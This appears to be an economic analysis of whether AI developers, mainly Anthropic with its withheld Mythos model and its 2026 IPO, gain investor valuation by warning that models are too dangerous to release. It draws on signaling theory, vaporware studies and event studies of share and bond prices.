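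If something convinces investors that the probability is 6% rather than 5%, the valuation rises by $100 billion. Suppose the developer holds back its best model for four months and loses a quarter of its sales as a result, with the rest coming from its older models. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, it would lose about $6 billion. If investors raised their estimate of the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the valuation would rise by as much. Even if the company sold nothing for those four months, it would lose about $23 billion, less than a quarter of what the extra percentage point would add.

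This leaves out time. Investors prefer money now to money later, so they discount future gains by a percentage for each year they wait. The table shows how much one extra percentage point of probability adds to today's valuation, depending on when the $10 trillion arrives.

| Wait for very capable AI | Discount of 10% a year | Discount of 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $100 billion |
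| 5 years | $62 billion | $33 billion |
| 10 years | $39 billion | $11 billion |
| 20 years | $15 billion | $1.2 billion |

If investors expect to wait 20 years for AGI and use a 25% annual discount rate, the extra percentage point of probability is worth less than the $6 billion of lost sales. The critics' argument therefore works only if investors think AGI is fairly close or are unusually patient. A developer can also benefit if investors come to expect AGI sooner. At a 10% discount rate and an unchanged 5% probability, moving the expected date from ten years away to nine adds about $19 billion to the developer's value.

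However, a higher valuation does not by itself give the company any cash. Suppose the developer sells $65 billion of new shares, as Anthropic did in May. At a valuation of $1 trillion the buyers get 6.5% of the company, and at $1.1 trillion they get 5.9%. The earlier owners keep an extra 0.6%, worth about $6 billion. If the investors' new optimism is mistaken, the earlier owners gain only that $6 billion, unless they sell their own shares before the price falls. So the gain from a one-point increase, which looked far larger than the lost sales, might barely cover them.

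The delay itself also has to raise the probability that investors give to far more capable AI. Releasing an excellent model could impress them just as much and bring in sales too. Ordinary financial news can move a valuation more than either. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances and while shares were falling worldwide. In the example, the probability would have to drop by five points to cause a fall that large.

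The formula suggests that talk of human extinction need not frighten investors away, because an investor choosing where to put money can ignore outcomes in which every investment is worthless. Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, remarks that if AI kills everyone, both perform identically. Warnings of lawsuits, bans or expensive accidents could deter investors, because those events would lower what AGI is worth to the company while leaving other investments intact.

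### What companies have told investors about AGI

OpenAI put AGI into its investment documents years before it had much revenue. After it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it told investors they would be wise to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits from disappointed investors has good reason to write this. But in the same documents, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, a limit that only matters if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. An investor could read the warning as a reason to stay away or as a description of what they stood to gain. OpenAI removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025, and its investors now hold ordinary shares.

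OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately tied the definition of AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

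OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies also agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would not depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so the AGI clause had little remaining effect. If OpenAI had once gained an advantage over Microsoft by describing its models as close to AGI, it no longer had this reason to do so.

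Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and usually writes "powerful AI" instead. The company still told investors in its prospectus that AI would transform every part of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic argued in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this.

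Rijo reports that in the November amendment Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic put this among the risk factors, warning investors that extra safety rules might soon apply, but also telling them that its models might soon be speeding up its research dramatically. If Anthropic expected this to happen, it had good legal reason to disclose it, whatever the effect on demand for the shares. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the prospectus is that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company, which would be surprising if it thought fear was its best sales pitch.

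### Safe Superintelligence

Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence, a company without a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion.

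In the formula above, a company with no current business is worth only the second part. If superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion to Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion valuation implies about a 0.3% chance of building it, or about 3% if investors expect to wait ten years and discount by 25% a year. Neither probability seems absurd for a group led by one of the field's best-known researchers. Investors also had some protection if the plan failed, because large companies pay heavily for such people. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, then hired its chief executive, Gross.

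Safe Superintelligence clearly needed investors to expect far more capable AI, since it had nothing else to offer them. Its founders' reputations were apparently enough to persuade them, and the company did not have to announce a frightening model and withhold it. It showed that a company can raise billions while promising to delay every release, although its investors may have doubted that the promise would last. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company might release something sooner than it had promised, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because people might benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

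Other investors have made similar bets since. In 2026 the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million. It hopes AI can build a system with the intelligence of "50,000 PhDs", according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. These sums are much smaller than the $65 billion that Anthropic, a company with rapidly growing sales, raised in a single round.

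### Does a company with large sales still need the promise?

The main difficulty for the critics is that Anthropic, unlike a company with no product, can lose sales by delaying a release. By 2026 it had thousands of large customers and had made a quarterly operating profit. But its operating loss over nine months was about 4% of its revenue, so a delay that reduced sales by a few per cent could determine whether it made a profit that year.

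However, withholding a model loses a developer less than the model's likely sales. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing power than it had. If it can't serve everyone, it can use the chips that would have run a withheld model to run an older one for customers who are still waiting. The delay then costs only the difference between what the two models would earn, which might be large or close to nothing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though it withheld Mythos from the public for most of that quarter, but it might have grown even faster without the delay.

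Anthropic's spending commitments are a stronger reason to think that it still needs investors. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it doesn't include salaries. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Amodei has warned that if you buy computing power for tenfold annual growth and get fivefold growth instead, "then you go bankrupt".

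Some of the financing becomes more expensive if growth disappoints. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a deal that lets Anthropic pay Broadcom for some of its leases with up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. Anthropic would have to give up more of the company if its share price were lower, so it needs investors to stay optimistic even after its IPO. But the deal also gives Anthropic a reason to release models quickly, because a delay that caused it to miss those targets would be costly.

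The commitments do not show that Anthropic needs investors to believe in AGI. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit. It then received about $79.4 billion from the IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and sold $26 billion of shares privately. Together these could cover more than three times the coming year's commitments. To pay the later bills from income, it might need to double or triple its sales, which is far less than the growth PitchBook thought its valuation required. Its founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders can't easily force them to pursue a higher share price.

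Anthropic could make a lot of money for a while if it stopped training new models. It keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partner fees. It needs so much capital because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and it would need less if they all slowed down together.

The critics' first step therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI loses more than a dollar on its operations for every dollar it earns, and it depends on investors to cover the difference. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Yet in September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing concerns about AI safety. Growing losses and disappointing revenue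 are also ordinary reasons to postpone an IPO. If investors had been as eager to reward talk of danger as critics suppose, this should have been a good time to sell them shares.

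## When withholding a model is a credible sign of its power

The second step in the critics' argument is that investors expect more of a developer once it announces that it is withholding a dangerous model. The announcement gives them good reason to do so only if a developer with a weaker model could not profit from making the same announcement. Economists have analyzed this kind of problem in detail for job applicants, salesmen and software companies.

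### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. An executive's claim that an unreleased model frightens the company's own staff is close to cheap talk. If investors paid more for companies that made such claims, every company would make them, and investors would learn nothing from them.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the formal version. A sender knows its type *t*, which here is how capable its model is, and sends a message *s*. A receiver, here an investor, then takes an action *a*, such as offering a price. Each side's payoff is u(*t*, *s*, *a*), and the message is called cheap talk when it does not directly affect *u*. With cheap talk, if every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order, every type will send whichever message brings the best action, so the receiver ends up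 taking the same action whatever the message. This applies to developers because they prefer a higher price whether their model is good or bad.

Talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree, as Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose that models score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Investors want to estimate the score correctly, and the developer wants them to overestimate it by 10 points. The developer can't credibly report the exact score, because investors would expect it to exaggerate, but it can credibly report whether the score is above or below 30. Investors who hear "below" will estimate 15, and those who hear "above" will estimate 65. A developer whose model scores exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which report it makes. Developers with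 lower scores prefer to say "below", and those with higher scores prefer "above". If developers wanted investors to overestimate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work and investors would learn nothing from the report.

A developer might want investors to be only slightly too optimistic if it expected them to punish it for disappointing them later, or if stronger claims would attract regulators. Frightening claims can attract regulators, so making them carries some risk. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory experiments in which senders revealed less when their interests differed more from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but consistently revealed more than it predicts. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may reveal less than these senders did.

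### Why withholding costs the wrong company more

A costly signal is an action that is evidence of a quality because someone without that quality would not benefit from taking it. The standard example is from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but a unit of it costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 1/2.

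Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y*, which is worse than 1 if *y* is more than 1. A more able worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is better than 1 if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups. Spence stresses that this works only because education costs the able less. In general, a signal separates the strong from the weak when

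**cost to the strong < gain from being thought strong < cost to the weak**

Now suppose a strong model would earn its developer $1.0 billion a month and a weak one would earn $0.2 billion. If investors think a developer has a strong model, its owners are $1.5 billion better off at the next funding round. Either developer can withhold its model for two months and say it is too dangerous to release, and investors can't test it.

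Two months of withholding costs the strong developer $2.0 billion in sales, so it ends up $0.5 billion worse off even if everybody believes it. The weak developer loses only $0.4 billion in sales and comes out $1.1 billion ahead. Changing the length of the delay doesn't help:

| Length of delay | Strong developer's net gain | Weak developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
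| 2 months | −$0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 4 months | −$2.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 8 months | −$6.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |

Both developers gain from a delay of less than 1.5 months, so investors can't tell them apart. Only the weak developer gains from a delay of between 1.5 and 7.5 months, and neither gains from a longer one. No delay benefits only the strong developer, because each month of delay costs a month's sales and the strong developer always has more sales to lose. Spence's condition requires that delay cost the strong developer less.

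Withholding alone therefore can't prove that a model is powerful. An investor who understands this won't pay extra for a company just because it has withheld a model, so the weak developer gains nothing by withholding. The strong developer would do better to release its model and collect the $2.0 billion.

Sobel notes that a company can sometimes inform buyers by "burning money", for instance on lavish advertising. This can work if the better company can earn the money back more easily, perhaps because satisfied customers return. Withholding a model is a worse signal of strength than burning money, because the strong developer has to give up five times as much as the weak one.

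A developer that gives up sales by withholding a strong model presumably has a reason for doing so, such as wanting to avoid a disaster. If investors already know that the model is strong, the lost sales are some evidence that the developer takes the danger seriously, but investors have to learn of the model's strength from another source.

### When a delay costs very little

The example assumes that the developer permanently loses two months of sales, but customers might wait. If 90% of those sales come in later, the delay costs the strong developer $0.2 billion and the weak one $0.04 billion. Both now gain by withholding, so investors again learn nothing. The same is true whenever the strong developer loses less than three-quarters of those sales. Postponed sales help the critics' case by making a delay a cheap form of advertising, but they also give investors less reason to take the delay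 as a sign of a powerful model.

Withholding a model could still be a credible sign of its power if customers will wait only for a strong model. Suppose the strong developer loses 5% of its sales because no other model can do the job, while the weak developer loses all of its sales to a rival. A month's delay then costs the strong developer $0.05 billion and the weak one $0.2 billion, so Spence's condition can hold. But with $1.5 billion to gain, the weak developer would delay for up to seven and a half months to pass as strong. By then a rival would probably have released something as good, and the strong developer's customers would no longer need to wait.

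A developer that is short of chips may also give up few sales by withholding a model, in which case its announcement is little evidence that the model is powerful. This is one reason it matters whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to offer Mythos widely, which people dispute. If a developer is short of chips because demand for its existing models is high, investors may reasonably find the shortage more impressive than the warning about the new one.

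### Evidence that a weak developer could not produce

Suppose the strong developer spends $0.05 billion using its model to find hundreds of serious flaws in popular software, and the software's makers confirm them. A weak developer would have to spend $3 billion on human experts to find as many. The strong developer nets $1.45 billion by publishing the results. The weak one would lose $1.5 billion by imitating it, so it doesn't try.

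A developer can show the software flaws its model has found without delaying the model's release, so investors should judge the model by the flaws rather than by the withholding. A responsible developer may still have to delay, because the software's makers need time to repair the flaws before attackers learn about them. In the meantime, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret report, which will let anyone check that the text is unchanged when the report is released.

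Tests by a government institute can also make it credible that a withheld model is powerful, as long as the institute chooses the tests and would report disappointing results too. Mythos had outside testers, though people disagree about how much their results prove.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) centers on the difference between claims that buyers can check and claims they can't. A diamond seller can guarantee a diamond's weight, but a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world has guaranteed nothing, because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Our model is too dangerous to release" resembles the doctor's claim, whereas "our model found this flaw in this version of this program" is more like the diamond seller's.

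Grossman also considered products whose quality is hard to check directly. A seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, and that warranty will cost a seller of bad cars more. Anthropic's deal with Broadcom works a little like this, because the interest rate rises if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. A company that expected to miss them would find those terms expensive. But the terms concern Anthropic's sales and don't guarantee anything about a particular model.

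When buyers can check claims, they can learn from what a seller leaves out. Grossman imagines a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. The salesman could always report all the facts, so a vaguer report must leave the buyer with an expectation of quality that is at least as high:

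**E[quality | report] ≥ E[quality | all the facts]**

But if the buyer understands how the salesman behaves, the buyer's expectations must be right on average, so the two sides of the inequality have the same average. That is possible only if they are always equal, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding facts.

For example, suppose there are equal numbers of models worth $100 billion, $60 billion and $20 billion to investors. If no developer publishes test results, investors pay the average, $60 billion. Developers with the best models then publish their results to get $100 billion. Investors will now pay only $40 billion, the average of the remaining models, for one without published results, so developers with middling models publish too. Only developers with the weakest models stay silent, and investors can tell that those models are worth $20 billion.

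Safety can stop this process by giving developers a respectable reason to stay silent. Suppose half the developers at each level really can't publish their results because the details would help attackers. Investors can't distinguish them from the weak developers who are hiding bad results. The silent developers are then worth $50 billion on average, so a developer with a $20 billion model gains $30 billion by withholding its results and citing security.

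Investors should therefore ask whether a missing figure would have helped an attacker. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for Mythos seems partly justified, because hackers could probably do little with that number. But outsiders don't know whether Anthropic had calculated the rate, so they can infer less from its absence than Grossman's buyers can from a seller's silence, since those buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.

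Even a detailed report can mislead a busy reader. Milgrom showed that when a buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman will choose the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he presents. An investor who reads only the highlights of a long system card should assume the same about the rest.

### Exposure after release, and the lessons of vaporware

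*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk and fully checkable claims as the two ends of a range. Most of what developers say about withheld models falls somewhere between them. A developer can exaggerate, but it may suffer for it later if it releases the model and people find out.

Suppose again that a two-month delay loses only 10% of sales, but that after the release there is an 80% chance that investors will discover a weak developer's exaggeration and cut its value by $2 billion. The weak developer gains $1.5 billion by withholding its model, but it can expect to lose $1.6 billion from being discovered and $0.04 billion in sales. The strong developer has no exaggeration to discover, so it still gains $1.3 billion. Investors can now reasonably conclude that a developer that withholds its model is strong.

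If the strong developer had lost all its sales during the delay, the threat of exposure would have deterred the weak one, but the strong one would still have had no financial reason to withhold. So a developer that wants to prove its strength does best with a delay that loses it few sales, followed by a release that anyone can test. It could also say in advance what the released model will be able to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how governments can make believable promises about AI, calls commitments of this kind "tying hands", meaning that they carry a penalty only if broken.

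Outsiders can't always find out whether a developer exaggerated a model's power, because the developer may never release the model it warned about, or may release a different version. For example, Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that some users of Mythos did not have. If Fable had been poor at finding software flaws, the company could have blamed the safeguards.

Research on software companies gives some idea of how much reputation can help. "Vaporware" is a product that a company announces well in advance and then delivers very late or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, found that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. They also modelled deliberate vaporware as a way to discourage rivals from developing competing products.

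Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, ask when customers should believe announcements of future products. In their model, a company privately learns whether its next product will be good or poor, then makes an announcement. Customers decide whether to wait for that product or buy an existing one. If this happens only once, the company wants customers to wait whether the product is good or poor, so they learn nothing from the announcement.

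If a company will launch another product later, it may tell the truth about this one. A company with good researchers gains more from being trusted next time, because its next product is more likely to be good. In one equilibrium, companies above a certain level of research ability admit when their product is poor, while those below it always claim their product is good. Customers should then give such claims some weight, but less than if every company were honest. At the final launch, companies no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, so customers again learn nothing from their claims.

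AI developers release models every few weeks and raise money repeatedly, so concern for their reputation should to some extent keep them from withholding a model just to make it seem powerful. This restraint would be weakest just before the owners expected to sell most of their shares, since they would care less about what investors thought afterwards. An IPO doesn't quite fit that description if the founders keep most of their shares and the company expects to need more money.

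Companies with little to lose also have the strongest reason to produce vaporware. Announcing a better product may stop customers from buying a rival's current product, but also the company's own. *Vaporware* (2008), a different paper with the same title, finds that a misleading announcement benefits only a company with a small market share and a promised product that is much better than the existing one. Such a company resembles the weak developer in the worked example. Mukherjee adds in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that scrutiny by consumers and the media makes vaporware hurt a company more afterwards.

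Withholding an AI model differs from announcing vaporware in some important ways. A vaporware company promises to sell soon a product it may not have built, while a developer that withholds a model claims to have already built something customers can't have. The vaporware company mainly wants customers to wait, which matters less to an AI developer whose customers pay by the month and can switch when a better model appears. Announcing a powerful model might also encourage rivals to build one instead of discouraging them.

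Investors also usually dislike delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that had missed a launch deadline and found that announcing the delay reduced their market value by 5.25% on average. A developer whose model is late anyway could therefore benefit from citing safety, because doing so might prevent a fall in its value. Citing safety takes almost no effort, so investors should be especially careful about accepting that explanation when a model was already behind schedule.

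### Does scarcity make a model seem more valuable?

Withholding a model might impress people for the simpler reason that they want what they can't have. In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) offered people a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. People rated the cookies as more desirable when the jar held only two.

Scarcity might well make a company keener to join a restricted programme like Glasswing. Whether it would affect investors the same way is less clear, since they are buying shares, not access to the model, and have more time and reason to think than someone choosing a cookie.

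Mystery may also help, at least with unusual products. In *What impact do new product rumors and pre-announcements have?*, Gill recommends letting ambiguous rumours spread about a revolutionary product, such as a solar-powered car, but giving specific information about one that is merely improved. A developer that wanted people to see its model as revolutionary might therefore prefer not to disclose some of its abilities. But this research is about consumers' curiosity, and a professional investor about to spend a billion dollars can ask for the details.

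### Which investors should be convinced

In Spence's example, employers know nothing about a worker except the signal. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend the example to employers who differ in how well they can judge ability directly. AI investors also differ in this way. Google owns part of Anthropic and took part in Glasswing, so it could try Mythos directly, while most people who later bought Anthropic's shares had to rely on what others said about the model.

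The theory makes different predictions for investors who understand the developer's incentives and can check its evidence than for investors who mostly see headlines.

| What the developer does | Informed investor | Uninformed investor |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds a model and publishes no evidence | Learns nothing, or suspects that the model is weak | May take the warning as proof of power |
| Withholds a model that it lacks the chips to serve | Learns about the shortage, but little about the model | May not know about the shortage |
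| Withholds a model and publishes flaws that software makers have confirmed | Believes that the model is good at finding flaws | May assume that it is good at everything |
| Lets an independent institute test the model | Believes in the abilities that the institute tested | May notice only that a government is worried |
| Promises an early release and says what to expect from it | Is partly convinced, if the developer will need investors' trust again | May be convinced even if no release follows |

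The critics' second step is therefore most plausible for uninformed investors, or for announcements backed by good evidence. Uninformed investors can still have a large effect on a company's value. Sceptics usually can't bet against a private company and can only decline to buy its shares, so the most optimistic investors tend to set the price. An informed investor who doubts a warning may also buy shares, expecting to sell them later to someone who believes it.

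Investors who bought Anthropic shares in May 2026, while Mythos was still restricted, had to rely on published evidence, whatever the company told them privately, and in a few cases their own access to the model. By the IPO in November, anyone could pay to try Fable.

If investors are well informed, a developer's valuation should rise when it publishes strong evidence about a model, and should not rise further because it withholds the model. Anthropic published its evidence about Mythos and announced that it was withholding the model at the same time, so its later rise in valuation can't be used to test this prediction.

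## How investors and the public have responded to warnings

Anthropic was still private when it withheld Mythos in April 2026, so it had no share price from which to measure investors' reaction. The available evidence comes from other companies' shares, studies of earlier model releases and, since 19 November, Anthropic's own shares.

### How to measure a reaction to news

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

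**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from the months before the announcement.

For example, finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Soaring Again* (2026) reports that around midday on 3 December Anthropic's shares were up 6.9% and the Nasdaq Composite index was up 0.5%. If Anthropic usually moved 1.5 times as much as the index (β = 1.5) and α were zero, its expected return would be 0.75% and its abnormal return 6.15%. But the 1.5 is a guess, because two weeks of trading is far too little to estimate β.

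An abnormal return also means little if the share price often moves that much. Researchers therefore prefer to average over many announcements, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. Listed frontier developers have delayed too few releases citing safety for researchers to do this.

### Security companies' shares after Mythos

Shares in security and software companies fell after news of Mythos leaked in March 2026, and again after Anthropic's announcement in April. The falls suggest that some investors believed what they had heard about the model's abilities, because a company that sells tools for finding software flaws is worth less if an AI model can do the same work more cheaply. The March fall came before Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos, so investors were reacting to news about the model, not to that decision.

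A fall in a rival's share price doesn't measure Anthropic's gain. If a security company worth $100 billion falls by 6%, its shareholders lose $6 billion. Anthropic might eventually earn some of that money, but so might OpenAI or Google, if investors expect them to build similar models soon. If competition makes security cheaper, customers will keep much of the money. Investors may also have feared that hackers would get hold of such models and embarrass the security companies, which would hurt those companies without bringing Anthropic any sales.

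In December, by contrast, security shares rose after Anthropic published research on possible attacks on encryption and the US National Security Agency then urged organisations to adopt stronger methods. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each rose about 13% on 3 December, while Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell about 11%. These figures are rough, since CoinGape is a cryptocurrency site and took them while markets were open. Still, the contrast makes sense because Mythos threatened to replace the security companies' work, whereas the encryption warning gave customers a reason to buy more of it.

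### What studies of AI news have found

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski carried out a much larger event study in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). They measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They then estimated each American company's exposure, meaning how closely its shares followed that growth, and compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

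Borri and colleagues studied 29 releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other developers. In the five trading days after a release by a leading developer, high-exposure shares beat low-exposure shares by 1.7%. After the researchers adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9%, and the evidence for it was fairly weak because it was significant only at the 10% level. Reactions to the other developers' releases were smaller. Some of the gain came before the release date, perhaps because people had heard that a model was coming.

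"Exposure" in this study doesn't mean that a company makes AI. Retailers had the highest average exposure, technology companies averaged close to zero, and the chipmaker AMD had one of the most negative exposures. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares during the period, so the study doesn't show how a release affected the company that made it. The share data also end in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos.

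If investors thought a new model brought AGI closer, bond prices might change too. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people come to expect either enormous wealth or extinction, since both give them less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around major releases, most of them closed models.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed. He looked at the 15 trading days on either side of each release. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all releases, the change was roughly zero.

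Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to explain why they would have opposite effects. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect different people to profit from them, but also warns that the release dates may have coincided with other economic news. He found no meaningful difference between the effects of stronger and weaker models. Bond investors therefore don't seem to have treated each impressive closed model as a sign that AGI was near, which is weak evidence against the critics' second step. But shareholders in a developer might react quite differently, because they own part of whatever it builds.

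Neither study measures the effect of a warning or a delay. Investors could welcome a release because it brings revenue and dislike a delay because it postpones that revenue. Borri and colleagues group releases by developer, and Björkegren groups them by whether the weights are open, so neither study shows whether releases with frightening announcements did better than those without.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to studying warnings. Investors "price" a risk if they demand a higher average return from shares sensitive to it. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and matched the topics to seven kinds of risk. Four appeared often enough to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

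Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to differences in stock returns. Shares that did well when such news increased earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that did badly when it increased, after the usual adjustments. But the largest peaks in the misinformation measure came mainly from news about policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen therefore thinks investors were responding to how clear the rules were, not to false information itself.

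Malicious use, the category closest to the danger Anthropic described in Mythos, showed no reliable effect. Shen had no testable measure for the failure of AI systems themselves, a category that includes misalignment. So the study gives critics no evidence that news of dangerous AI attracts investors, but it doesn't rule that out for an individual developer. The *Journal*'s coverage of AI risk grew from 0.31% of its articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, so investors were reading about the risks while putting record sums into AI.

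### Demand for Anthropic's shares

In the months before Anthropic's IPO, people on Wall Street suggested valuations of up to $2 trillion, then as little as $1.1 trillion when technology shares fell. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* says the company first offered its shares at $70 to $78 each. The company eventually charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, and sold about 19% more shares than planned.

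Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer in Anthropic's IPO. The orders came to roughly $500 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. That total probably overstates how much they wanted to buy, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more. Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*, report that investors in Japan asked for $9.4 billion of shares and got $3 billion.

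News reports have given the size of the sale as $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion and $107.3 billion. The final figures from Anthropic (2026) show how these fit together:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original IPO | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Whole IPO | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
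| IPO and private sale together | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The $107.3 billion figure includes the original IPO and the private sale but not the extra shares, while the $93.5 billion figure includes the extra shares but not the private sale. Anthropic's founders received about $2 billion of the total for their own shares.

Investors bought all these shares even though the prospectus warned them about the dangers of AI. The warnings didn't prevent the sale, but that doesn't mean they attracted investors. Suppose the warnings reduced orders from eight times the shares on offer to seven. Demand would still have been very strong. Orders would also have reached seven times the shares on offer if the warnings had raised them from five.

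Investors also had many other reasons to buy. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that funds that copy a share index, and so buy without forming an opinion about the company, could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year.

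Individual investors are probably the most likely to react to alarming headlines. They traded about $772 million of Anthropic's shares on the first day, the most for any IPO since one research company began counting in 2012. But that equaled less than 1% of the value of the shares sold in the IPO, so professional investors, who could study the company's accounts, must have supplied most of the demand.

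### Two warnings while the shares were trading

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the Nasdaq fell 2.2%. The shares lost all of that gain within days and recovered it within another week.

| Date | Share price | News around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 (IPO price) | Anthropic sets the price |
| 19 November | $97.17 at close, after a high of $115.10 | First day of trading |
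| 20 November | $87.28 during trading | AI shares fall widely |
| 24 November | About $82 before the market opened | Axios reports that AI developers' staff fear their unreleased models |
| 25 November | $73.85 at its lowest | AI shares remain under pressure |
| 30 November | $106.45 at close | Anthropic announces a delay; reports of an encryption discovery |
| 3 December | $121.04 at close | US government urges a move to stronger encryption |
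| 4 December | $126.00 during trading | The rally continues |

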